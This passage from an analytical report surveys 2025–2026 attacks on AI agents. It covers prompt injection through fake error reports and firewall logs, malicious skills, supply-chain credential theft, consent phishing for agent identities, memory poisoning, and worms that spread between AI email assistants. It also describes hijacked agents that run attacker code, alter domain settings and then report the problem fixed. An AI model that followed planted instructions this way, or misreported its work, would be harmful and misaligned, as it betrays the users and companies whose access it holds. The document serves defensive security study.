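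GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The agents have read-only access by default, and separate jobs make any changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover workflows that a team gives direct write permission, or jobs that a team writes itself. Read-only access would not have prevented GitLost, because the agent only had to read a file it was allowed to read and post a comment, which was part of its job.

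In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi explains the attack with the "lethal trifecta", Willison's term for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *GitInject* (2026) finds the same combination in agents that review code from outside contributors. These agents read a stranger's text while holding a token for the repository, and they can often run commands and post public comments. A company can prevent theft by removing any one of the three. But an attacker who wants to damage or alter something doesn't need to send data out, so an agent that reads untrusted text and can make changes is still at risk.

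### Agentjacking: a fake error report

Sentry collects error reports from websites and other software so that developers can fix the faults. A website needs a key to submit reports, and the key has to be in the page's public code because the reports come from visitors' browsers. Sentry considers this safe because the key can't be used to read reports, but anyone can use it to submit a made-up error.

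In June 2026, the security company Tenet showed that an attacker could use a fake error report to take over a developer's coding agent. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains that the attacker formats part of the report to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing a fault. When a developer later asks an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, takes the false advice as the solution, and runs the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges.

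Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) lists what that code could reach, including keys to cloud services, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. Agentjacking can therefore lead to credential theft, and an attacker could use the stolen keys from another computer.

Tenet reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent it. Muncaster does not give the number of attempts or a separate figure for each agent, so it is unclear whether the attack worked much less often on some agents than on others.

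Agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test code, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. Researchers usually demonstrate such attacks on their own accounts, as Noma did, but these agents were in normal use at companies, with whatever protection the companies had given them. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because it found a working key for each and could have submitted a false report. This is a weaker finding, since some of these organisations may have no agent that reads their errors.

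Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June, six days before publishing it. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that Sentry responded with a content filter, but that a broader fix remains difficult. A filter can block known wording, but like Microsoft's classifier, it has to distinguish hostile instructions from ordinary ones, and genuine error reports often include instructions for fixing the error.

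### Ghostjacking: a blocked request

Tenet extended the attack to two more services and presented the results as "ghostjacking" at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August 2026. One of the services was Cloudflare, which runs a firewall that many companies place in front of their websites. When the firewall blocks a suspicious request, it records it in a log. An attacker can therefore place text in the log by sending a request that the firewall is certain to block.

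The text causes no harm until an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent mistook the planted text for a security finding about the company's domain settings and changed the settings in response. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the agent could read the logs through one connector and change the settings through another. Its changes would let the attacker receive the company's web traffic and email, which could include password resets for other services. The agent then reported the problem as solved.

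The attack worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer versions have since replaced. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, but enough to show that the attack did not succeed just by luck.

The other new target was Datadog, a monitoring service. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog website keys in public places and used this kind of key to plant a false alert. Claude Code then ran the attacker's command, which stole cloud credentials. Tenet also returned to Sentry and got its AI agent, Seer, to repeat a false fix as its own conclusion. When a coding agent queried Seer about the error, Seer returned the attacker's advice as Sentry's analysis, and the coding agent ran the code.

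Tenet reported its findings to all three companies in June. According to SC Media's account of ghostjacking, Tenet says that everything fixable was fixed before the talk, but that the companies acknowledge they cannot close the underlying gap themselves. That is plausible, since a firewall log has to include what attackers sent to be of much use to investigators. The customer decides whether the agent that reads the log may also change the domain settings.

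### The claim about half of the Fortune 500

Coker (2026), in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall*, reports Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable to ghostjacking. The supporting figures are that 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a customer of either service is vulnerable only if it has also connected an agent that reads the logs and can take harmful action.

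Tenet searched for companies with a suitable Cloudflare arrangement and found at least 48 organisations that might be susceptible. It confirmed that six of them were in the Fortune 500, which is 1.2% of the list, whereas half would be 250. The true number is probably higher than six, because outsiders cannot see every company's set-up and the search apparently covered only Cloudflare, but no published evidence suggests that it is close to 250.

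Tenet sells protection against rogue agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered its commercial launch on 17 June, eight days after Tenet published the agentjacking attack. Tenet also told the DEF CON audience that the "real fix" is software that watches what an agent is about to do and can stop it, which is close to what it sells. This commercial interest is a reason to discount its estimates of how many companies are at risk. The demonstrations require less trust in Tenet, since Sentry responded to the first with a filter and other researchers can repeat the steps.

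### How often planted instructions work

Most of these demonstrations used one carefully prepared attack. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) instead tested many models against the same large set of attacks. They built an agent that could fetch web pages and search a fictional company's knowledge base, which held a secret about a project. A user asked the agent to summarize a blog post containing instructions hidden from human readers. An attack succeeded if the agent looked up the secret, put it into a web address and requested that address from the researchers' server.

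The researchers wrote the instructions in 89 ways and made 12 versions of each, including the unaltered original, for a total of 1,068 attacks. They ran each attack once against each of the 28 models. They sent the agent directly to the hostile page without filters or other defences, so the results measure only the model's own resistance.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
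| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% |

Five models leaked the secret in more than 10% of attacks, and 15 leaked it in fewer than 2%. Model size did not explain the difference. The largest Qwen model did worse than a much smaller one, while the larger of two Hermes models did far better than the smaller. Rall and colleagues think training matters more, and point to OpenAI's practice of training models to prioritize the developer's and user's instructions over text returned by tools.

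Disguising the instructions usually made them less effective, because it made them harder for the models to follow. Some wordings that had been public since 2023 still worked, which suggests that several developers had not trained their models against even the best-known attacks.

Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each attack has an independent 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. For a model with no failures in 1,068 attacks, the usual statistical rule gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the true rate. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and attackers can use other kinds.

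Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all 1,068 of the general attacks in 2025, but Tenet's tailored attack got past Sonnet 4.6, a later model in the same series, nine times out of ten. The tasks also differed. An agent summarizing a blog post has no reason to open the company's knowledge base, so a planted request to open it stands out, whereas an agent fixing errors is supposed to look for recommended fixes and apply them. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that Tenet also had one AI agent rewrite an attack on another, using each refusal to learn what wording the target would accept.

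Park describes another test from 2026, in which a passport image contained hidden instructions for an agent to leak other customers' records. The test covered 13 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and the attack fully or partly succeeded against nearly every vendor.

These tests do not measure how much resistance has improved since 2025, because their attacks and tasks differ from those Rall and colleagues used. Newer models may well resist the old attacks better. A fair comparison would run the old attacks and newly tailored ones on each generation of models, and report results after one attempt and after many.

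### Why approval prompts lose their value

Tenet advises companies to require a person's approval before an agent runs any command. This could have stopped GitLost, where the agent posted a private file in a public comment without review. A developer asked to approve that comment would have had a good chance of noticing the file.

A coding agent's requests are harder to review. In one afternoon it may ask dozens of times to read files, run tests or install packages, and almost every request will be harmless. A developer who approves 100 requests a day approves about 22,000 in a working year. If only one of them is hostile, a quick approval is right for all the rest, so the developer is likely to pay less and less attention.

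The hostile request may also look reasonable. In agentjacking, the developer has asked for a fix, and the agent proposes to run what appears to be Sentry's recommended fix. An approval prompt that displays only the command doesn't show that a stranger wrote the recommendation. Even a developer who opens the original report will see what looks like genuine advice.

The argument is stronger than the evidence on how people behave in this situation. The published accounts of Tenet's work do not report whether developers refused the hostile commands when asked, and its success rates measure what agents did. Companies could find out by occasionally showing developers harmless test requests they should refuse, much as many already send staff fake phishing emails.

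If attention fades with repetition, companies should save approval prompts for rare and serious actions. A company may change its domain settings only a few times a year, so a request to change them would stand out if the agent did not also ask permission to read every file. Tenet's free tool for Claude Code and Cursor asks for approval of every command, but it also blocks outgoing network connections by default. That block works even when the developer has stopped reading the prompts.

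## Attacks through the software and suppliers around the model

EchoLeak and agentjacking worked only if a model followed instructions in a stranger's text, and developers can train a model to resist such instructions. That training does not protect against an attacker who gets into the connectors, skills and code libraries around the model.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in early 2026 attackers had made no breakthrough against the leading models themselves and used older methods to attack the software and suppliers around them. Many of these attacks could have hit any business software, and in some the AI system simply held the data or keys. In others, the attacker needed the agent to do something the attacker could not.

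### ServiceNow: an agent that anyone could command

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from outside programs such as Slack, so an employee can order a laptop without logging in to ServiceNow. For each message, ServiceNow has to identify the program and the employee sending it. The program identifies itself with a fixed secret, and ServiceNow then links the sender to an employee's account.

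In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which secures business software, found a flaw in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, and the account-linking step asked only for an email address. Anyone who knew the secret and an employee's email address could impersonate that employee, even an administrator, without a password or a second factor. The flaw's official number is CVE-2025-12420, and AppOmni calls the attack BodySnatcher.

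Costello considered the impersonation a small risk without the agents. An attacker could have sent the help desk a message in an administrator's name, but the answer would have gone to an address the attacker didn't control. The agents made the risk serious because an internal workflow would run any active agent that the impersonated employee was allowed to use, even one that the company had never made available in a chat channel. One example agent that ServiceNow supplied with the application could create records in any table of the customer's database. In the demonstration, Costello had this agent create a user and make that user an administrator. Costello then reset the new account's password and logged in.

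The agent asked for confirmation before each of these changes. The attacker couldn't read the address where its questions were sent, but could wait about ten seconds and send a message telling it to proceed. ServiceNow required a person's approval before a dangerous action, as Tenet recommends for coding agents, but this did not protect against the attack because the attacker could give the approval.

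ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after AppOmni reported it, by replacing the secrets and removing the example agent. Customers who host the software themselves had to install an update. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) rates the flaw critical, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but that claim is hard to check, and AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents.

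The attacker did not need to steal an employee's credentials. They used a secret belonging to ServiceNow and obtained a new administrator account through the agent. AppOmni therefore recommends requiring a second factor when linking an outside user to an account, and switching off unused agents. ServiceNow's management console flags agents that have been idle for 90 days.

### McKinsey's Lilli: an old flaw under a new assistant

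McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli, answers questions using decades of the consulting firm's research. Most of the firm's more than 43,000 employees use it. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the start-up's automated attack agent reached Lilli's main database on 28 February 2026, within two hours of starting and without a login. CodeWall says McKinsey's published policy on reporting security flaws led the agent to suggest the firm as a target.

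Lilli's technical documentation was public and listed more than 200 addresses that accept requests from other software. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database. McKinsey's developers had protected the search text against SQL injection, but not the accompanying field names. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* notes that conventional scanners had missed this gap.

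CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages in the database, stored in readable form. Consultants use Lilli to discuss strategy, clients' finances and possible mergers, so its chat history records what the firm was working on. An intruder reading it would not have to work out which documents mattered, as they would in an ordinary file store. The same flaw exposed 57,000 user accounts, and CodeWall also found 3.68 million passages from the research library.

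CodeWall also lists 728,000 files, but according to ig.technology, McKinsey said that it stored the underlying files separately and that they were never at risk. McKinsey also said that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that client data was compromised. The two accounts may be compatible, because a database can list a file's name and location without containing the file.

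An attacker needed no credential to reach any of this, and CodeWall does not report taking one. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, said that this "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". That is right for the chat messages, since Lilli only stored them. Rai was more worried about Lilli's 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how it answers. They were in the same database, and the flaw let an attacker change them as well as read them. An attacker could have slanted the advice Lilli gave to every consultant, or removed the rules about what it must not disclose, without changing its code.

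CodeWall says it did no more than confirm the flaws. A company can record every change to a database table, so CodeWall overstates when it says that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". Its narrower claim, that companies rarely apply version history or monitoring to their prompts, is more plausible. McKinsey closed the open addresses on 2 March, the day after CodeWall reported them.

### Malicious skills

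In both of those cases the attacker had to find a fault in a reputable company's software. With a skill, the attacker writes the software and waits for somebody to install it.

OpenClaw is an agent with extensive access to the computer it runs on, and its users can add skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported malicious packages that posed as OpenClaw skills and contained hidden code. Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that a skill could use the agent's access to run commands, download more malware, and find and send out local data. A legitimate skill that handles passwords carelessly may also expose them to another skill or a planted instruction.

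Developers' and managers' computers often store passwords and keys, so such a skill is likely to lead to credential theft. Google did not report how many victims there were or establish whose credentials, if any, the skills took. The attackers used OpenClaw mainly as a way onto the computer, much as they might use a fake browser extension.

ClawHub now has VirusTotal scan every published skill. The scan examines what the code does, and ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. This should catch crude theft. The scan has less to examine when the package contains only a short program that will download its instructions later from a server, although the attempt to connect may itself look suspicious.

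PromptArmor, an AI security company, built a skill of that sort for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes an employee who asks Cowork to check a contract against a proposal, using a skill found online. Cowork allows a skill to include up to 20 extra files, and one of this skill's files was a malicious script. The script produced a genuine report on the two documents. It also got around the sandbox meant to block network access, collected commands from PromptArmor's server, ran them and sent back the results.

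Cowork acts with the permissions of the signed-in employee, so those commands could reach anything the employee's agent could. In the demonstration, the attacker listed the employee's Outlook messages through an MCP server available to Cowork, then retrieved a whole email thread about a deal. The attacker could access SharePoint files, chat history and data from connected plugins in the same way. Pressing the stop button ended the agent's turn, but the script kept running in the background.

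The commands ran inside Microsoft's sandbox and used connections that already existed for the employee, so the attacker didn't need the employee's password or a copy of a token. The attacker targeted Cowork itself for its live access.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August. The mitigation also helps against planted instructions, which could have used the same gap in the sandbox as malicious skills. Companies still have to decide whether employees may give an agent code written by a stranger, when many companies would not let them install an ordinary program from the same source.

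### Changing a skill that the user already trusts

Cowork keeps each user's skills in a folder in that user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store. Anyone who can write to the folder can change what the agent does the next time it uses one of those skills. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes Altered Security's demonstration of this attack, in which the fictional victim is the new finance chief of a fast-food chain.

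In one demonstration, an employee has a skill that summarizes the newsletters in her private Gmail account every morning. The attackers send her a fake message from the personnel department that tricks her into handing over a login code, which gets them tokens for her Microsoft account. They use the tokens to open her OneDrive and replace the skill's instructions. The new version still summarizes the newsletters, but it also gathers personal details from her mail and saves them to OneDrive, where the attackers can read them. The stolen data included a credit card number and some temporary work passwords.

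This attack begins with the theft of the employee's credentials, and defences against phishing could have stopped it at that stage. The stolen tokens opened only her Microsoft account, but the attackers reached her Gmail without logging in to it, because she had connected it to Cowork and Cowork followed the altered file. An investigator who listed only the services the tokens could open would have missed her Gmail, the mailbox that lost the most.

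Heil also reports the speaker's caveats that the attack worked for about two months and that writing a poisoned skill that Cowork would carry out took a lot of trial and error. The attackers still relied on the model, since they had changed its instructions and not its code. PromptArmor's malicious script, by contrast, needed the agent only to start it.

### LiteLLM and the theft of keys from build machines

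Programmers build most software from packages that other people have published in public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package usually runs with the same access as the program that loads it. If that program is a company's agent, the package may be able to read the agent's database password, its cloud keys and the key the company uses to pay for a model.

LiteLLM is a popular package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. It is attractive to thieves because it is likely to have access to the keys for several providers. In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, claimed to have compromised LiteLLM and several other projects, including Trivy, a tool that companies use to scan their own software for flaws.

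Google Threat Intelligence Group says that the criminal group TeamPCP got in through compromised PyPI packages and malicious pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The group then planted a program called SANDCLOCK, which stole credentials (Amazon cloud keys and GitHub tokens) from build environments, the machines on which companies automatically assemble and test their software. TeamPCP made money from the keys by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups.

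The thieves stole credentials on a large scale from companies whose build machines ran the code. These credentials belonged to non-human identities, and they were powerful because build machines need powerful keys to do their job. LiteLLM was a way to reach those keys. The thieves would have wanted the same cloud keys from a package unrelated to AI, and they used one such package, Trivy.

Google adds that an intruder with access to a company's AI systems could use them in an attack, for instance by having an internal assistant look for sensitive files. It does not report that TeamPCP did this. Stolen keys for AI services have a more immediate use, because they let someone else run models at the victim's expense.

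Australian police arrested two men on 26 August 2026 whom they believe to be members of TeamPCP. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) gives their ages as 21 and 23. According to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, the younger faces eight charges, including unauthorized modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime. *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that, according to authorities, more than 500,000 credentials were stolen across all of the group's alleged supply chain attacks. The share that came through AI packages is not public.

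### Malware in a coding assistant's workspace

On 8 September, two weeks after the arrests, Google described another of the group's programs, a credential stealer called Dustmaker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Dustmaker takes tokens from the memory of the machines that run GitHub's automated jobs, and the group uses them to publish altered versions of packages. These versions pass automated trust checks because the tokens are genuine, so each theft can make another possible.

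Dustmaker also adds or alters files in the hidden project folders that AI coding assistants use as their workspace. Developers seldom look in these folders, which already hold many of the assistants' own files, and Google is concerned that the malware will go unnoticed there. Coding assistants commonly read standing instructions and settings from the project folder, so a changed file might also affect what an assistant does the next time a developer opens the project. Infosecurity Magazine's account of Google's finding does not include this second risk.

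Knowing whether the altered files steer the assistant would help establish what the attackers were after. If Dustmaker only hides in the folder, removing the malware ends the problem, but if the files steer the assistant, a developer could delete the malware and still have an agent following the attacker's instructions.

UNC6780 also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. A buyer can sign in to the victim's AI service as a customer without having taken part in the original break-in. Dustmaker's code is now openly available, and Google expects other groups to copy its methods, so the arrests may have a limited effect even if the police arrested the right people.

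### The Mastra packages

State-backed attackers have used the same route. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that a group linked to North Korea, STARDUST CHOLLIMA, put one malicious npm package into 131 of the packages that make up Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. The installer automatically fetches any other packages that a package requires, so a developer may receive a malicious package without having heard of it.

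The attackers altered 131 packages, but that count doesn't show how many companies they reached. A single company building one agent might install a dozen of the packages, and some of the rest may have hardly any users. In its announcement, CrowdStrike doesn't say how many victims there were, whether the attackers stole credentials, or whether they wanted Mastra's agents in particular or simply access to developers' computers. CrowdStrike calls the AI ecosystem "the next supply chain battleground", and the case is reasonable evidence for that claim because a capable group chose an AI framework as its way in.

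### Salesloft Drift: tokens held for hundreds of customers

A company can check every package it installs and still be exposed through a vendor. Many AI products run on the vendor's computers and reach the customer's data through OAuth, a standard for delegated access. Someone at the customer approves the product on a consent page, and the service that holds the data issues the vendor a token. The vendor accumulates tokens from all its customers.

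Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It added what it learned to the company's customer records in Salesforce, using access tokens held by Drift's owner, Salesloft. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export records from customers' Salesforce systems. Google's investigators estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. These included security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks.

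Salesloft's later investigation found that attackers had been in its GitHub account between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there. The attackers exported the Salesforce records and searched them for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and passwords, which customers and support staff sometimes paste into support cases. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

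Customers never held the stolen credentials that gave access to their data. Requiring employees to use security keys instead of passwords gave no extra protection against this attack, because Drift's tokens worked without an employee login. Customers could limit what Drift was allowed to read, or watch for large exports by an application that normally handled one sales lead at a time.

Drift's AI played no part in the theft. The thieves sent the chat agent no messages and planted no instructions, and they would have gained as much from a scheduling tool with the same permissions. An AI product may still increase the loss if customers grant it wider access than they would give a scheduling tool, so that it can answer more questions.

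Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an attack framework built on AI agents, to search GitHub for a related kind of credential, the secrets of OAuth applications. Anyone who holds such a secret can act as the application, and the attackers' agents went on to take further actions inside the affected organisations. The AI in this case was the attackers' tool, and the credentials belonged to applications. Each secret gave access only to the organisation where the application was registered, so the exposure was smaller than at Salesloft, which held the tokens of hundreds of organisations.

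Microsoft's system for agent accounts could let a breach at one supplier reach many of its customers. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint gains access to every agent based on it, including agents in other companies' directories. Compass Security's warning about stolen blueprint credentials therefore applies across companies. If a vendor offers an agent to 500 customers through one blueprint, an intruder at the vendor may be able to act as that agent at all 500.

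### BluePhishing: an agent that the victim approves

An attacker can also pose as such a vendor. In November 2026, the security company Proofpoint demonstrated an attack in which an employee approves an outsider's agent on a genuine Microsoft page. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) argues that Microsoft's system for agents closely follows its older system for applications and has inherited many of its weaknesses. Criminals have tricked users into approving fake applications for years, a technique called consent phishing.

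Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, sets out the stages:

1. The attacker creates a blueprint in their own Microsoft cloud account and chooses the permissions that its agents will ask for.
2. The attacker sends someone at the target company a link to Microsoft's real consent page.
3. If that person approves, an entry for the blueprint appears in the company's directory, and Microsoft automatically allows it to create agents there.
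4. The attacker signs in with the blueprint's own secret, creates an agent inside the company's directory and receives a token for it.

One approval was enough for up to 250 agents. The attacker also needs the company's directory number and the identity of an employee to name as the agent's sponsor, the person responsible for it. Proofpoint says outsiders can find such identifiers without breaking in.

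The automatic permission in the third stage is part of the design. According to Microsoft's documentation, a service uses its blueprint to create agents, and an honest vendor needs to do this for each new customer. But a person who approves one assistant may not realize they are also allowing the vendor to create more accounts later.

The access an attacker gains depends on who clicks. An ordinary employee can delegate only their own access, whereas an administrator can approve permissions for the whole organisation. In Proofpoint's test, the new agent read information about the company's users and groups. This would help an attacker plan a further attack, but reading everyone's mail would require the victim to approve much broader permissions.

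The agents can also inherit permissions from the blueprint. In the tests, inherited user permissions did not show up in Entra or in Microsoft Graph, the interface software uses to query Microsoft's services. An administrator who inspected a suspicious agent might therefore underestimate what it could do.

The attacker never steals a password or token. The secret belongs to the attacker's own blueprint, and Microsoft issues the token to an agent that the company has accepted in a formal sense. CoPhish, an earlier attack, did steal a token (Datadog Security Labs, 2025). An agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio presented a login button and passed the resulting token, which carried the victim's own access, to the attacker.

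Neither attack exploits a language model. CoPhish uses an agent to present a phishing page. In BluePhishing, the "agent" is a non-human identity, and an ordinary script could use its token as well as an AI system could. The label "agent" may still help the attacker, because employees at many companies now expect requests to connect a new AI assistant.

Antipov reports no evidence that criminals have used BluePhishing, and eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) also presents it as a demonstration. Proofpoint told Microsoft about BluePhishing before publishing. In the same month, Microsoft was planning to let ordinary Entra users create blueprints by default, which Antipov says will expand the attack surface.

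Proofpoint recommends restricting who may approve outside blueprints, checking the permissions they request, and watching the Entra logs for new agents. Restricting approval on the consent page matters most because, according to Proofpoint, a company cannot take away a blueprint's ability to create agents once the blueprint is in its directory.

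## How attackers keep control of an AI system and reach others

The supplier that stole its rivals' prices through the pump maker's assistant may be able to get next quarter's prices without sending another email. The first email is still in the buyer's mailbox, and the assistant may retrieve it and follow its instructions again when she next asks about seals. Attackers also have more reliable ways to keep control of an assistant, and some of these can spread the attack to other people's assistants.

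### The promptware kill chain

Security teams often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a series of stages from the first entry to the final theft or damage. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI systems. It defines "promptware" as text, images or audio that an attacker designs to work like malware by exploiting the model inside an application. The paper divides these attacks into seven stages and records which ones appeared in 36 published studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

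| Stage | What it means for an AI system | Incidents, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or standing instructions should have prevented | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model follows instructions to find out which files, tools and agents it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions remain available after the model's first response to them | 17 |
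| Command and control | The system keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches another agent, application or user | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data or a changed record | 36 |

In attacks on AI systems, reconnaissance comes after the break-in, because an attacker who plants text on a web page may not know which application will read it. In ordinary intrusions, attackers usually study the target first. Attackers can also skip or merge stages of the attack.

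No incident covered more than five stages. Counting the rows of the incident table gives 22 that covered at least four, although the abstract says "at least twenty-one" and the introduction "at least fifteen". The 22 include none of the three incidents from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026.

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have become more elaborate. That is probably true, but they give no rule for choosing the 36 cases, and the first worm attracts more attention than another simple data leak. Three of the nine five-stage cases, including the only one with reconnaissance, come from earlier papers by co-author Ben Nassi.

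The classification is also generous. EchoLeak, GeminiJack and ForcedLeak each count as four-stage attacks. One of the four stages is persistence, which is counted because the planted text stayed in a place that the assistant searched. Nine of the 17 cases classified as persistent are of this kind. The table lists EchoLeak's privilege escalation as the automatic mixing of outside email with internal files, which is how Copilot normally worked.

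### Persistence with and without retrieval

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of persistence. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the planted text sits in an email, document or calendar invitation and has no effect until a search selects it. A search might return the supplier's email whenever the buyer asks about seals, but probably not when she asks about her holiday allowance. If she deletes the email and no copies exist, the attack ends.

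Retrieval-independent persistence uses the assistant's memory, a feature that saves facts and preferences from one conversation and adds them to the model's input in later ones. An instruction saved there reaches the model whatever the user asks about, but the model may not follow it. Brodt and colleagues write that this kind of persistence guarantees reactivation, which is strictly true only if reactivation means that the model receives the instruction again.

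Changing the buyer's password would not end either kind. A new password locks out anyone logging in with the old one, and revoking her sessions disables stolen tokens, but the supplier never had a password or a token. When the buyer signs in again, her assistant searches the same mailbox and loads the same memory, with the same permissions.

### CoSnitch: instructions saved in memory

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. One let a link run an attacker's request as soon as the page opened, and another let Copilot send what it found to an outside server. The third let an attacker write to Copilot's memory.

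Varonis published a web page containing instructions hidden from human readers. When a user asked Copilot to summarize the page, Copilot fetched all of its text, followed the hidden instructions, and saved the attacker's words as a memory. The user received an ordinary summary. In one test, Varonis used a false memory to make Copilot describe a software vulnerability as harmless. An IT worker who relied on that answer might leave the vulnerability unpatched.

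Varonis reports that the memory survived password changes, revoked sessions and device re-enrollment. It calls the effect permanent, but users could delete the memory in Copilot's settings, though many wouldn't know to look there.

Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them on 18 August 2026. They are tracked together as CVE-2026-24301 and rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRadar. Varonis has seen no sign of real attacks. Because the flaws were in a consumer product, the direct risk to companies came from employees who used it for work or connected work accounts to it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, had a similar problem. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes an attack on it that combined memory with data theft, which Microsoft has since patched.

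Some businesses already try to write to assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 real businesses, including a security vendor. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. A click opened the user's assistant with a request to summarize a page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time.

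A saved memory can also direct an assistant to fetch new instructions. In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had ChatGPT save an instruction to check a public GitHub page for commands. An attacker could then give ChatGPT new commands at any time by editing the page. This is one of the two cases of command and control in the kill chain study. The technique requires both persistence and a way to fetch outside text, so an assistant without web access is much harder to control this way.

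### ChatMate: live control of a session

The EchoLeak team had to decide in advance what their email would ask for. An attacker with live control can read one answer before choosing the next question. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of the data security company Rubrik, demonstrated this against Microsoft 365 Copilot in an attack called ChatMate, which it presented in August 2026. Fiehler (2026), in *Phantom Keystrokes*, outlines how it worked:

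1. An employee uploads a Word document with hidden text and asks Copilot to help with an ordinary task.
2. The text causes Copilot to run the attacker's code in its code interpreter.
3. The code gains administrator rights inside the sandbox.
4. The code uses a separate flaw in the cloud infrastructure to break out onto the underlying server, which has internet access.
5. The attacker sends requests to the employee's Copilot session over a two-way connection and reads the answers.

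The attacker had the employee's access to company data throughout, without having to log in. Ending the session would probably have cut the connection, but changing the password would not have removed the document, which could have restarted the attack the next time someone gave it to Copilot.

Lahav calls this kind of attack "remote prompt execution" and describes ChatMate as the first publicly documented example. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an earlier attack on Copilot in which one click caused it to keep fetching instructions from the attacker's server, and each new instruction could depend on Copilot's previous answer. Lahav acknowledges that the two methods are closely related. Reprompt used Copilot's normal web access and ran automatically, whereas in ChatMate a person typed the requests and saw Copilot's full replies.

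Forkast reports that Microsoft patched the infrastructure flaw, CVE-2026-32193, in June 2026 and paid the researchers $48,000. Later that summer, Cato's ReLeak researchers reported another way for data to leave the interpreter's sandbox.

### Spread from one mailbox or document to another

A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated an AI version called Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They wrote an email that told an AI email assistant to copy the email's instructions, along with private data, into its replies. Each recipient's assistant stored the reply in the database it searched. When the assistant later retrieved that message to write another reply, it could copy the instructions again. The worm stopped spreading at any recipient who did not use such an assistant.

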